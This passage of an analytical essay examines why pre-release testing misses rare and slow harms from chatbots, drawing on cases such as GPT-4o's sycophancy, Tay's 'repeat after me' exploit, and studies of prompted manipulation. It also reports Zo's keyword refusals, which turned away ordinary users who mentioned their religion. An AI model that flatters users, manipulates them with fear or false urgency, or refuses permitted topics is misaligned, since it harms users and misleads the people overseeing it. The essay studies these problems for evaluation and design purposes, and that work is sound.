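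Some evidence suggests that participants were doing more than dutifully completing a task. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people earned their full fee after two exchanges but averaged seven. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders held in participants' first session, before they had practised the task, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Part of the effect lasted for months, which would be odd if people had only been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Still, everyone in these studies had signed up to take surveys. A direct test would measure the opinions of people who came across a persuasive chatbot in daily life, which none of these experiments did.

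The objection is weaker for personal advice. Nobody paid the users in the Claude conversations, and the conversations with severe signs of harm often lasted dozens of exchanges and sometimes more than 200. Some users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. People going through a break-up or an illness probably read a chatbot's replies more closely than a survey participant reads an argument about taxes.

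## Why testing before release misses these harms

Before releasing a chatbot or a feed, companies usually have reviewers read sample replies, let some users try the new version, and compare its average scores with the old version's. These tests catch common, easily recognised faults. They can miss harm from steering because it affects only a few people, builds up over weeks, or changes the ratings that should have revealed it.

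### Rare harms in small samples

Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible to a chatbot's flattery, the share that a simulated chatbot learned to target in experiments by Williams and colleagues. If a company tests its chatbot on 100 randomly chosen users, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of them is susceptible. It would need 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one who is. Even then, one bad experience among 149 would be easy to dismiss as an outlier.

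Susceptible users also have plenty of ordinary conversations. If 5% of theirs go wrong, the failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations overall (0.02 × 0.05). The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% when n is about 3,000. This assumes that every conversation comes from a different person. If the company instead collects 30 conversations from each of its 100 panel members, there is still a 13% chance that the panel includes nobody susceptible, and in that case reading more of their conversations would not help.

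Reviewers also have to recognise the failure when they see it. If they overlook half the cases, they need to review about 6,000 conversations, and they may overlook more than half when the failure looks like kindness. OpenAI's expert testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but did not report sycophancy.

A product can show no failures in testing and still fail many times after release. A company that sees no failures in 3,000 test conversations can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the product has 100 million conversations a week, that could still mean up to 100,000 failures a week.

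### Averages that hide a few people

A randomised experiment doesn't rely on anyone recognising a bad reply. The company gives the new version to one group and the old version to another, then compares an outcome such as well-being. But it normally compares averages. If the new version lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations in 2% of users and does nothing to the rest, the average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations.

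The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the average effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power).

| Share of users harmed by 0.5 standard deviations | Average effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
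| 100% | 0.5 | 63 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 157,000 |

By comparison, the six-month study of alternative feeds by Stray and colleagues had 9,386 participants in total. A large technology company could put 157,000 people in each group, but it would have to measure their well-being, which is much harder than counting clicks.

If the company knew who was susceptible, it could study only those people and would need just 63 in each group. Finding those 126 people would take about 6,300 screening interviews. But the designers would first have to guess correctly what makes someone susceptible, which they are unlikely to do for a harm they haven't foreseen. Searching through many subgroups afterwards can produce false positives, just as testing many outcomes does. With 20 independent subgroups, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

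Average well-being can even rise when a new version harms some users. If the other 98% of users each gained 0.02 standard deviations, the average would rise by about 0.01, and the company would have a reason to release the version that harmed the 2%.

### When every reply is acceptable

Suppose a woman is 50% sure that a colleague is undermining her. She asks an AI assistant, which replies that her worry is understandable and that the colleague may feel threatened by her. The reply is kind and properly hedged. It raises her odds by a fifth, which makes her about 55% sure, and few reviewers would object to that. If she asks 15 times and each reply has the same effect, she ends up about 94% sure, although she has learned nothing new about her colleague.

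The example assumes that each reply adds to the effect of the last. She might instead get bored of the subject, or a friend might talk her out of it. A reviewer who judged the 15 replies separately couldn't tell which of these happened.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The paper calls this claim the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. A trajectory is the sequence of a person's interactions with a system over time, including how the system adapts and how the person changes.

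They give three causes. The first is salience. A dangerous answer can be copied and shown, but a slow loss of interest in other people's opinions leaves no such clear evidence. The second is attribution. Someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it, may be using it because of the isolation, or both. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score, while a study of people requires researchers to decide which outcome to measure, for how long, and compared with what.

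Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a system safe for sustained use just because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. They say this holds even for samples of long conversations if reviewers label only the final answer.

They also warn against treating repeated use as harmful in itself. Repetition helps people learn, and advice is often meant to change what people do. They cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness for a while after use. Anyone who claims that a trajectory is harmful should therefore specify the bad outcome and examine whether the AI contributed to it.

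This position paper doesn't measure how much safety work neglects trajectories or how common the resulting harms are. Its comparison with social media suggests what to look for in chatbots but is not evidence that chatbots have the same effects. The point about what a test of outputs can establish is still sound, because it depends only on what the test measured.

### When the ratings change with the user

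A company could follow its users for months and still be misled if it asked only about their satisfaction. Suppose a lonely man starts talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings. He hopes it will cheer him up, and he wants to keep seeing his friends twice a week. These invented figures show what happens next.

| | First week | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with friends | Two a week | One a month |
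| His rating of the chatbot at the time | 6 | 9 |
| Rating by the standards he had in the first week | 6 | 3 |

The company sees his rating rise from 6 to 9. It could know about the last row only if it had asked him at the start what he wanted from his evenings. Even then, how to judge the change might be debatable, since he may have discovered that he likes a quiet life. Carroll and colleagues' examples show that no simple rule settles which version of a person should judge, but a company that records only current satisfaction won't notice that it has this choice to make.

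Ratings can also rise because unhappy users leave. If 60 of 100 users rate a product 8 and the other 40 rate it 4, the average is 6.4. If half of the second group quits, the average rises to 7, although nobody likes the product any better.

A short trial before release avoids some of this, because the new version has had little time to change anyone. However, existing users may already have adapted to the previous version. If that version flattered them, they may rate a more honest one lower.

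### Paying people to find failures

Researchers first studied how to find unforeseen errors in classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 pages contain any. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of pages of each kind, staff would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless. (The paper says "95% error rate", but its sums work only with 5%.) Those 20,000 pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The firm can't rely on complaints, because it may never hear about a page the classifier missed.

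A common shortcut is to check the items the classifier is least certain about. This finds what researchers call known unknowns, but it steers the search away from unknown unknowns, the cases where the classifier is confident and wrong.

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game. They paid players one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. In the first version, players waited up to a few hours for other people to check their entries, so they could not tell how well they were doing. The researchers then showed players the classifier's result immediately, but players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since those were easier to find. The researchers therefore set up a separate task for offensive pages the classifier had missed, and paid more for errors it had made with high confidence.

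In the final version, 27% of the pages that players submitted for the hate speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample chosen to include many uncertain cases. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that players found were severe, meaning that the classifier had rated an offensive page as harmless with complete confidence. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups, so each could point to a whole area that the designers had missed.

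Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of the search. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It learns to go by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog a cat. Their method takes items the classifier is confident about and groups those with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then chooses which items a person should check, up to a fixed budget. Each check earns

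u = (1 if the classifier was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost of the check

where γ sets how much the cost matters. The method first checks one item from each group. After that, it favours groups that have produced many errors but keeps returning to groups it has barely explored. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that it worked in tests on images and on the sentiment and subjectivity of text.

The method assumes that errors cluster together and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. If either assumption fails, it may do no better than a blind search. It also searches only an existing collection, so it can't discover the white dog problem in a collection without white dogs. Attenberg and colleagues' players, by contrast, could bring in pages that nobody at the firm had thought of.

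A similar game might well have exposed Tay's "repeat after me" command, because its effect was immediate and obviously wrong. The game would be less useful for finding steering. Both methods need someone who can say what the right answer was, but questions such as whether to forgive a brother often have no right answer. A player also can't discover in one afternoon that a chatbot would leave him lonelier after a month. And because players go looking for errors, their success rate doesn't show how common the errors are in ordinary use.

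### Tests with scripted and simulated users

Developers can test a chatbot over several turns by scripting a user or having another model play one. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat for every version. They can show whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, or expresses more certainty about a quarrel as the user repeats the same story. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which a user reveals things, the pauses between sessions, and whether memory is on.

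Some tests count how often a model attempts persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that four models tested in August 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, almost always made an attempt on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, but did so less often on unambiguously harmful topics. In a repeat of the test, newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. These counts are useful for comparing versions, but they don't show whether anyone would have believed the models.

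Companies now publish more of these results. OpenAI released its first public sycophancy evaluations with GPT-5, after the trouble with GPT-4o. But published scores still need careful reading. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report for that model, released in October 2026, switches between two older models for comparison so that the new one always scores better, most clearly on sycophancy.

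Simulated users have two weaknesses. First, they may behave differently from people, and a model may respond to them differently. When Google DeepMind researchers compared synthetic conversations with real ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often in the synthetic ones. Simulated distress or dependence is also no evidence that a person would feel either. Second, someone has to think of the users to simulate. A designer who never imagined that a gambler might ask for encouragement will probably not simulate one, so the test can have the same blind spot as the product.

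### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and so can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

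The evidence for this approach comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants gave an opinion, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read cards that argued for one side. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. In the other, its instructions didn't mention these tactics and included a rule against deceiving anyone.

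The researchers also measured whether people would act on their new opinions. For example, participants could sign a petition, or give up part of a bonus to invest in their chosen fund or try the supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies about policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet the extra tactics often made no significant difference to the outcome. On policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more than the cards did, and the two did not differ significantly. The model was most effective on investments, where both versions also made people more willing to stake real money. It was least effective on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an opinion people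 already held.

Participants changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other people or encouraged participants to doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. They are still a good reason not to judge a model by counting its manipulative phrases, which is all a test of outputs can do.

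Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested its system only on Americans could be badly wrong about Indian users.

These studies show much better than output tests whether a model can change what people think and do, but they have gaps where the earlier evidence of harm is most worrying. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship, romance or mental health, whereas Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for harm in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Each participant had one conversation, and the researchers measured its effects straight afterwards. The measure of success also includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily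 predict behaviour in the real world.

The studies were also too small to detect harm to a few people. An even split would put about 1,120 people in each condition for each subject. For a measure such as the 0–100 opinion scale, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. If only 2% of people were susceptible, each of them would have to move by about six standard deviations to produce that average. (The researchers mostly analysed yes-or-no outcomes, so this is a rough guide.)

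The threshold is also limited because Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which somebody uses a model to do harm. Nobody misused GPT-4o when it became sycophantic. A model could stay well below the threshold and still flatter millions of people because of how its developer trained it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on manipulation that includes independent testing. In a summary that thezvi quotes, Google lists the thresholds the model might be approaching without safeguards, which cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, but not manipulation. That is mildly reassuring about deliberate campaigns, but it has little bearing on whether the model is good company for a lonely person over six months.

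### Long randomised trials

The most direct way to learn what months of use do to people is to assign them at random to different systems and follow them. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) defines the quantity that such a trial should estimate as

effect = Φ(X₀, Γ) − Φ(X₀, Γᶜ)

where X₀ is the person's state at the start, Γ is one trajectory of use, Γᶜ is a comparison trajectory, and Φ gives the state the person ends up in.

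The second term is essential because people change even without the chatbot. Suppose that a chatbot's users score 60 out of 100 for loneliness at the start and 50 two months later. If similar people without the chatbot went from 60 to 45, it left its users five points lonelier than they would have been, even though their loneliness fell. Nobody can both use the chatbot and go without it over the same two months, so a trial estimates the difference by comparing the average scores of two randomly chosen groups, one with the chatbot and one without.

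A study could measure the effect of a chatbot's flattery by comparing its users with people given a less flattering version. A comparison with people who have no chatbot would help to show whether the product is worth having. Li and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, such as the style of reply or the use of memory, and measuring people repeatedly. Following people beyond a single session helps to distinguish momentary relief from lasting change.

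Ibrahim and others found that three weeks with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and left them less satisfied with their contact with other people. Testing a single conversation could hardly have revealed these effects. Fang and others randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and ways of interacting with a chatbot for four weeks, and found that the assignment made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did fare worse, but they chose how much to use it, so unhappy people may simply have used it more. Without random assignment, researchers could easily have mistaken this correlation for proof of harm.

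Long trials can detect slow changes. They can also detect satisfaction rising at people's expense if researchers ask participants at the start what they want and check later whether they got it. But long trials don't remove the problem of averages. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the sample needed in the earlier example from 157,000 people per group to about 80,000, which is still far more than most academic studies include. The results will also look better than they should if people harmed by the chatbot are more likely to drop out.

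A six-month trial may also finish after the company has replaced the model it tested. The results are more likely to remain useful if the trial compares practices that the company will carry over to later models, such as remembering users' personal troubles or training on their ratings.

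## What designers can settle early, and what it costs

A company that waits six months for trial results will learn a great deal about its product, but millions of people will already be using it. David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive.

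Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today those effects are obvious, but the car is hard to change.

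Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning they can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also cite his advice to keep several options open and to choose options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost.

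### Why later correction is hard

The dilemma applies even to software that can be replaced quickly, as when OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Restoring an old version doesn't undo the new one's effects on the people who used it. Turning off X's ranked feed, for example, did not move its users' opinions back. Someone used to discussing every quarrel with an assistant may also have lost the habit of discussing them with friends.

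A recommender also changes its own data. Once everybody has used it for a year, the company has no record of what they would have chosen without it. Collingridge called a similar trap in energy planning the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then use more because the supply is there, and the forecast turns out to be right. A recommender that shows people more crime news because it predicts they will want it can make its own prediction come true in the same way.

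Money is the third obstacle. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct later control. Suppose a less hostile ranking would reduce a feed's revenue by 3%. Before launch, that loss is only a forecast. Once the feed earns $1 billion a year, somebody has to propose giving up $30 million, and the people whose bonuses depend on that money will ask how certain the harm is. Competition makes this worse, because a company that corrects its product may lose users to competitors that don't.

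### How much correctability to buy

Croy raises a good objection to Collingridge's advice to monitor a system and keep it easy to change. Both cost money, and a developer can't spend the whole budget on them. Deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. The mistakes might be trivial. If a problem is urgent, a less flexible solution that works sooner can also be reasonable.

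Croy's answer is that ignorance is usually partial. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of cars. Designers of chatbots and feeds are now closer to the position of 1990, at least for flattery and provocative posts, and they can make rough estimates. A safeguard that shortens the time until correction is worth buying if

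cost of the safeguard < chance of a serious fault × harm per week × weeks saved

If a fault that does $5 million of harm a week has a 10% chance of occurring, a safeguard that would reveal it four weeks sooner is worth up to $2 million. These figures are invented, and the real ones would be very uncertain. A bigger problem is that most of the harm falls on users and the people around them, so a company that counts only its own losses will buy too little protection.

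### Choosing the objective and the people who judge it

An objective is easiest to change before anyone's income depends on it. A developer can write down what the system is supposed to achieve, list the ways it could score higher without achieving that, and measure at least one outcome it isn't trained on. A measure of this kind exposed the bias in the hospital software that predicted spending instead of illness.

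A pleasant personality is also a design objective, even if nobody calls it one. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, of five models trained to sound warmer and friendlier. This training made the models less reliable, including on medical questions, and more likely to agree with false beliefs. Developers who make an assistant warmer should therefore recheck its accuracy afterwards.

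A better objective usually costs more to measure. An app records clicks for free, but finding out whether people are glad they spent the evening on it takes surveys that most will ignore. An app designed around the better objective may also earn less, at least for a while.

The developer also has to decide whose feedback counts. Training on users' ratings can reward flattery. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so one compromise would be to use thumbs-downs to find faults and leave thumbs-ups out of training. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, and it wouldn't remove the problem, because people also press thumbs-down when they hear something true but unwelcome.

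Pooling ratings from different audiences reduced political divergence in small simulated tests, though a model trained on them can still give each user the answers they want to hear. Unlike most users, paid experts can judge whether advice about a medicine is correct. But they are expensive, and they bring their own values to questions such as how to treat a difficult parent.

### Learning while in use

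A system that learns from the public after release can change in ways its last test didn't cover. The simplest protection is to separate what it stores for one person from what it learns for everyone.

Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* reports that chatbots hosted by the company Pandorabots can remember details within a conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything they retain globally. The company's chief executive, Lauren Kunze, says these safeguards defeated several attempts organised by 4chan trolls to corrupt Mitsuku, a prize-winning bot on the platform. This is a company's account of its own product, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A troll can still get a rude reply in his own chat, but the next user won't see it.

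Wolf and colleagues suggest another way for software to learn safely. They describe Candid, a social media platform whose software learned from people's posts to classify them, and withheld those that scored too badly. The software learned something about human conversation without publishing anything itself. If it made a mistake, the harm fell mainly on the person whose post it blocked, and the researchers recommend letting that person appeal.

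Both methods slow the system down. A chatbot that waits for approval will be slow to learn new slang or news, and approval needs staff. Approval also works better against obvious abuse than against the subtler failures in earlier sections. A supervisor would reject a racist slur at once but might approve a thousand kind replies that together teach the system to take its user's side. To catch that, the supervisor would have to compare the whole system before and after learning.

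### What the system remembers

With memory, an assistant doesn't have to ask the same questions every day, and it can give better advice. It can also use what it remembers to flatter the user, as tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed.

Designers can choose a middle ground between an assistant that remembers everything and one that remembers nothing. The assistant could keep facts such as an allergy and drop its guesses about the user's character. It could ask before using something from a conversation about a divorce in a conversation about work. Li and colleagues recommend a clear permission boundary for this reuse, and suggest that the assistant ask users to confirm or correct recurring assumptions. If a woman says during a bad week that her sister is selfish, an assistant without that check may still assume so when it gives her advice a year later.

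These proposals are sensible but largely untested. They would also annoy users, who dislike permission requests and tend to click through them. Limiting memory protects against some slow harms but hides others, because an assistant that forgets can't notice that someone has asked the same anxious question on 15 evenings.

### Which decisions it may advise on

Microsoft (2018) published guidelines for conversational AI two and a half years after Tay. It asked designers to think hardest about bots that affect people in consequential ways, such as those that help with employment, finances, physical health or mental well-being. Designers of these bots should pause and ask whether people are needed to provide judgement, expertise and empathy. Microsoft also advised designers to tell users that they may be talking to a bot, be open about its limitations, and keep it to its purpose. A bot that takes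 pizza orders, for instance, should avoid discussing race, gender, religion and politics.

A bot that takes pizza orders should stick to that purpose, which also makes it easier to test because fewer things can go wrong. This advice is less useful for a general assistant, whose purpose is to talk about whatever the user brings up. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and which had not been a primary focus. A scope that designers set before release can be out of date within months, so somebody has to keep checking what people use the product for.

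Referring a user to a professional can also leave them worse off. It helps if a doctor or counsellor is available and affordable, but otherwise the user may get no advice at all or turn to a worse source.

### Zo, the chatbot that refused too much

Microsoft also drew the limits badly. In December 2016, nine months after it shut down Tay, it released another chatbot, Zo. A spokesperson described Zo to Vanian (2016) as an experiment in conversation. Zo avoided the subjects on which Tay had embarrassed Microsoft. It declined to discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter, and when someone asked if Hillary Clinton was a crook, it answered that politics was not something to discuss casually, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

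Quartz's reporter talked to Zo on and off for more than a year and found that it reacted to particular words regardless of context. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened, but when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It chatted about going to church on Sunday but brushed her off when she said that a song had played at her bar mitzvah. If she kept mentioning forbidden subjects, it left the conversation.

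Microsoft's chatbot Zo spoke like a teenage girl and presented itself as a friend. A Jewish or Muslim teenager who confided in it would have found that it wouldn't discuss her religion. Microsoft presumably never intended this, so the fix for one blind spot had created another. The new one was harder to notice from outside, because people are much less likely to share a screenshot of a refusal in a private chat than one of a chatbot praising Hitler.

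The refusals didn't fully work either. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reports that BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" and to give an opinion on the death of Osama bin Laden, although Microsoft had programmed it to ignore religion and politics. Microsoft said it had corrected these errors. After Quartz asked for comment in 2018, Zo became somewhat less sensitive to a few terms, such as Iraq and Iran, but not to most others.

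Microsoft's reasons were understandable, because in 2016 it was much easier to block a word than to teach a program to tell whether a user was confiding in it or provoking it. But a word filter also blocks harmless messages. If 5% of the messages that mention Islam are attempts to bait the bot, blocking every mention stops 19 innocent messages for each attempt. A test that counts only offensive replies would miss this. Designers who add a refusal should therefore also test it on ordinary people who have a good reason to raise the subject, and count how many it turns away.

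### A comparison group left without the feature

Early choices won't prevent every harm, so a company also needs ways to notice the harms that remain. One of the most useful is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't receive a new feature while everyone else does. If the two groups later differ in loneliness or in how they see their political opponents, the feature probably caused the difference.

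A holdout has to start before the feature reaches everybody. The experiments on X suggest that removing a feature later may not undo its effects.

Holdouts can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose a feature raises revenue by 2%, and a company with 100 million users and $1 billion in annual revenue withholds it from 1% of them. The company loses 1% of 2% of its revenue, or $200,000 a year. It gets a comparison group of a million people. If 16% of them answer a survey about their well-being, that makes 160,000, which is just enough to detect the example in the last section where a new version harmed 2% of users by half a standard deviation. (The people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and the feature may affect who answers.)

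The larger burden may fall on the people in the holdout, who miss out if the feature turns out to be useful. On a social network, they still interact with people who have the feature, so the comparison will miss part of its effect.

A holdout also shows only what the company measures. OpenAI ran a small comparison like this for GPT-4o before release, measuring ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It later admitted that these were not the right signals for detecting sycophancy.

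### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives an update to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, waiting between stages. Fewer people encounter a fault before the company can stop it, although faults are no less likely. OpenAI took two days to release its April 2025 update to all users and realised by the fourth day that something was wrong. With 500 million weekly users, a first stage of 1% would have limited the exposure to about 5 million.

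OpenAI might not have noticed the problem at that stage. A hundredth of the users would have produced roughly a hundredth of the complaints, and the small trial had already suggested that people liked the new model. A staged release works if the company decides in advance what to look for, including things other than approval, and what would make it stop. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress, and they did not usually hold up a launch.

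This system delays improvements and requires the company to run several versions at once. Each stage also has to be short to be practical, so it will catch faults that appear within days but miss those that take months.

### Monitoring

Wolf and colleagues believe the least Microsoft owed the public was to have people monitor Tay, especially in the first 24 hours. They think this would have kept all of the offensive tweets from the public, and that the attackers, seeing no result, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune.

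For this to be true, people would have had to read each tweet before it went out. That was feasible. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so 17 reviewers working at once could have kept up if each tweet took ten seconds to review. Tay's replies would have been a little slower, and Microsoft would have had to pay for three or four shifts of reviewers.

The same method is impractical for a large chatbot. Reading 100 million conversations a day at one minute each would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days. Companies therefore have to rely on samples and automatic detectors, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is in a harmful pattern, and a detector catches 90% of those users but also flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it will correctly flag about 900 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 8% of the users it flags will be in a harmful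 pattern.

A detector like that could justify a mild response, such as having the assistant mention another explanation for a colleague's behaviour, but not locking people out of their accounts. Li and colleagues argue that measures should be stricter only where the evidence of harm is stronger. They also warn that a chatbot shouldn't become confrontational just because a conversation is repetitive, citing research on social media in which exposure to opposing views could increase polarisation.

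Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A company can't see that somebody has become more isolated over three months without keeping and analysing three months of intimate conversations. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, asking for consent and limiting how long the data are kept. Letting users report a pattern would also help, because most complaint forms are designed for reporting a particular message, and harm that develops slowly may not come from any single one.

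### A tested way back

A company that finds a fault in an update needs to be able to undo the update without causing another fault. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the earlier version still existed, and the withdrawal went well for a product of that size.

Other companies have had more trouble keeping old versions out of use. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft accidentally brought Tay back on 30 March 2016 while testing repairs. The bot kept repeating "You are too fast, please take rest", and the message appeared in more than 200,000 people's feeds. By xAI's account, Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025 also began when an update accidentally restored old instructions. So it makes sense to rehearse a withdrawal before it is needed, and to check that tests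 and updates don't bring back retired versions.

Withdrawing a faulty model may not remove the whole fault. While it was live, users rated its replies, and it may have saved notes about those users. If the company uses those ratings in the next round of training, or the old model reads those notes, part of the fault survives. The company can avoid this by recording which version each rating and note came from, so that it can exclude those from the faulty one. This takes little work if engineers do it from the start and may be impossible later.

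### The argument about learning in public

Microsoft's 2016 defence of Tay had some merit. Peter Lee wrote in the company's post that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people, that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that developers need to iterate "with many people and often in public forums". He added that they should do so with great caution, step by step, and without offending people. In 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that its tests wouldn't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

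Wolf and colleagues reject most of this. They argue that software that learns from strangers always has some weakness like the one exploited in the "repeat after me" attack, so its developers should expect to be surprised and prepare for it. They don't claim that Microsoft should have predicted that particular attack. In 2008 they warned that not knowing how such software will behave is itself an ethical lapse, and in 2011 they said they would prefer it to be "boringly predictable". They think a university ethics board would probably have turned Tay down.

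They want developers to replace the public experiment with a controlled early environment and volunteers, changing one thing at a time and recording how the bot responds. They also call for something like an ethics board for all learning software that interacts with the public, openness about what the developers don't know, and more testing and longer delays before developers release the software to a limited public.

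Wolf and colleagues are right that Microsoft could have learned a lot from a few thousand volunteers, and that calling something an "experiment" brings obligations. The demand to test such software thoroughly before release is harder to meet, because some effects depend on months of use, on the customs of a whole platform, or on uses that nobody has invented yet. Volunteers who know they are in a study may also behave too well to reveal these effects. If developers had to rule them out first, they could hardly release anything. Wolf and colleagues don't estimate what people would lose from the delay.

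Lee is right that some lessons come only from public use, but that doesn't mean the first public use should involve everyone on Twitter, with no one checking what the bot posts. Microsoft could have learned almost as much by releasing the bot to a small group and delaying each tweet. Developers of a new system would do better to ask what they can learn only in public, and how few people they need to expose to learn it. Testing for insults may take a few hundred people for a day, while testing an adviser that remembers its users may take many thousands for a year, with their consent and a comparison group.

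Li and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that long studies delay useful products. They would require little evidence for a tool that does one isolated task and much more for a persistent personal adviser, and would let developers try reversible safeguards while waiting for stronger evidence.

### Who decides which influence is acceptable

All of these measures assume that somebody has decided what counts as harm, and at present that is mostly the company. Some of its employees think carefully about this, but they also depend on the product's success, and a few hundred people can't represent everyone who uses it. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in 2025 when it wrote that "a single default can’t capture every preference".

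Designers could instead let users choose, for example by telling an assistant to be blunt or a feed to show less politics. A choice made calmly in advance is better evidence of what people want than an impulsive click. But people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the chatbot that took their side, and many would probably choose it from a menu too. Users also can't consent for others. Wolf and colleagues illustrate this with a fatal crash involving a Tesla on autopilot, where the car's driver had opted in to the technology but the driver of the lorry it hit had not. Similarly, when a chatbot encourages a man to cut off his brother, the brother is affected without having opted in.

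Collingridge distrusted relying on a few experts to set the limits. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge preferred to share power among different interest groups and give each a veto. For a chatbot, these groups might include users, their families, clinicians and the developer. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them real influence. Giving every group a veto could also block useful products, much as Carroll and colleagues' strictest rule often prevents a system from doing anything.

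No single group seems suited to deciding everything. Users can reasonably choose an assistant's tone and the subjects in their feed. Rules that apply to every company are a better way to handle deception, or the exploitation of an illness that a user has mentioned, because users can't object to what they don't notice.

### What the law requires

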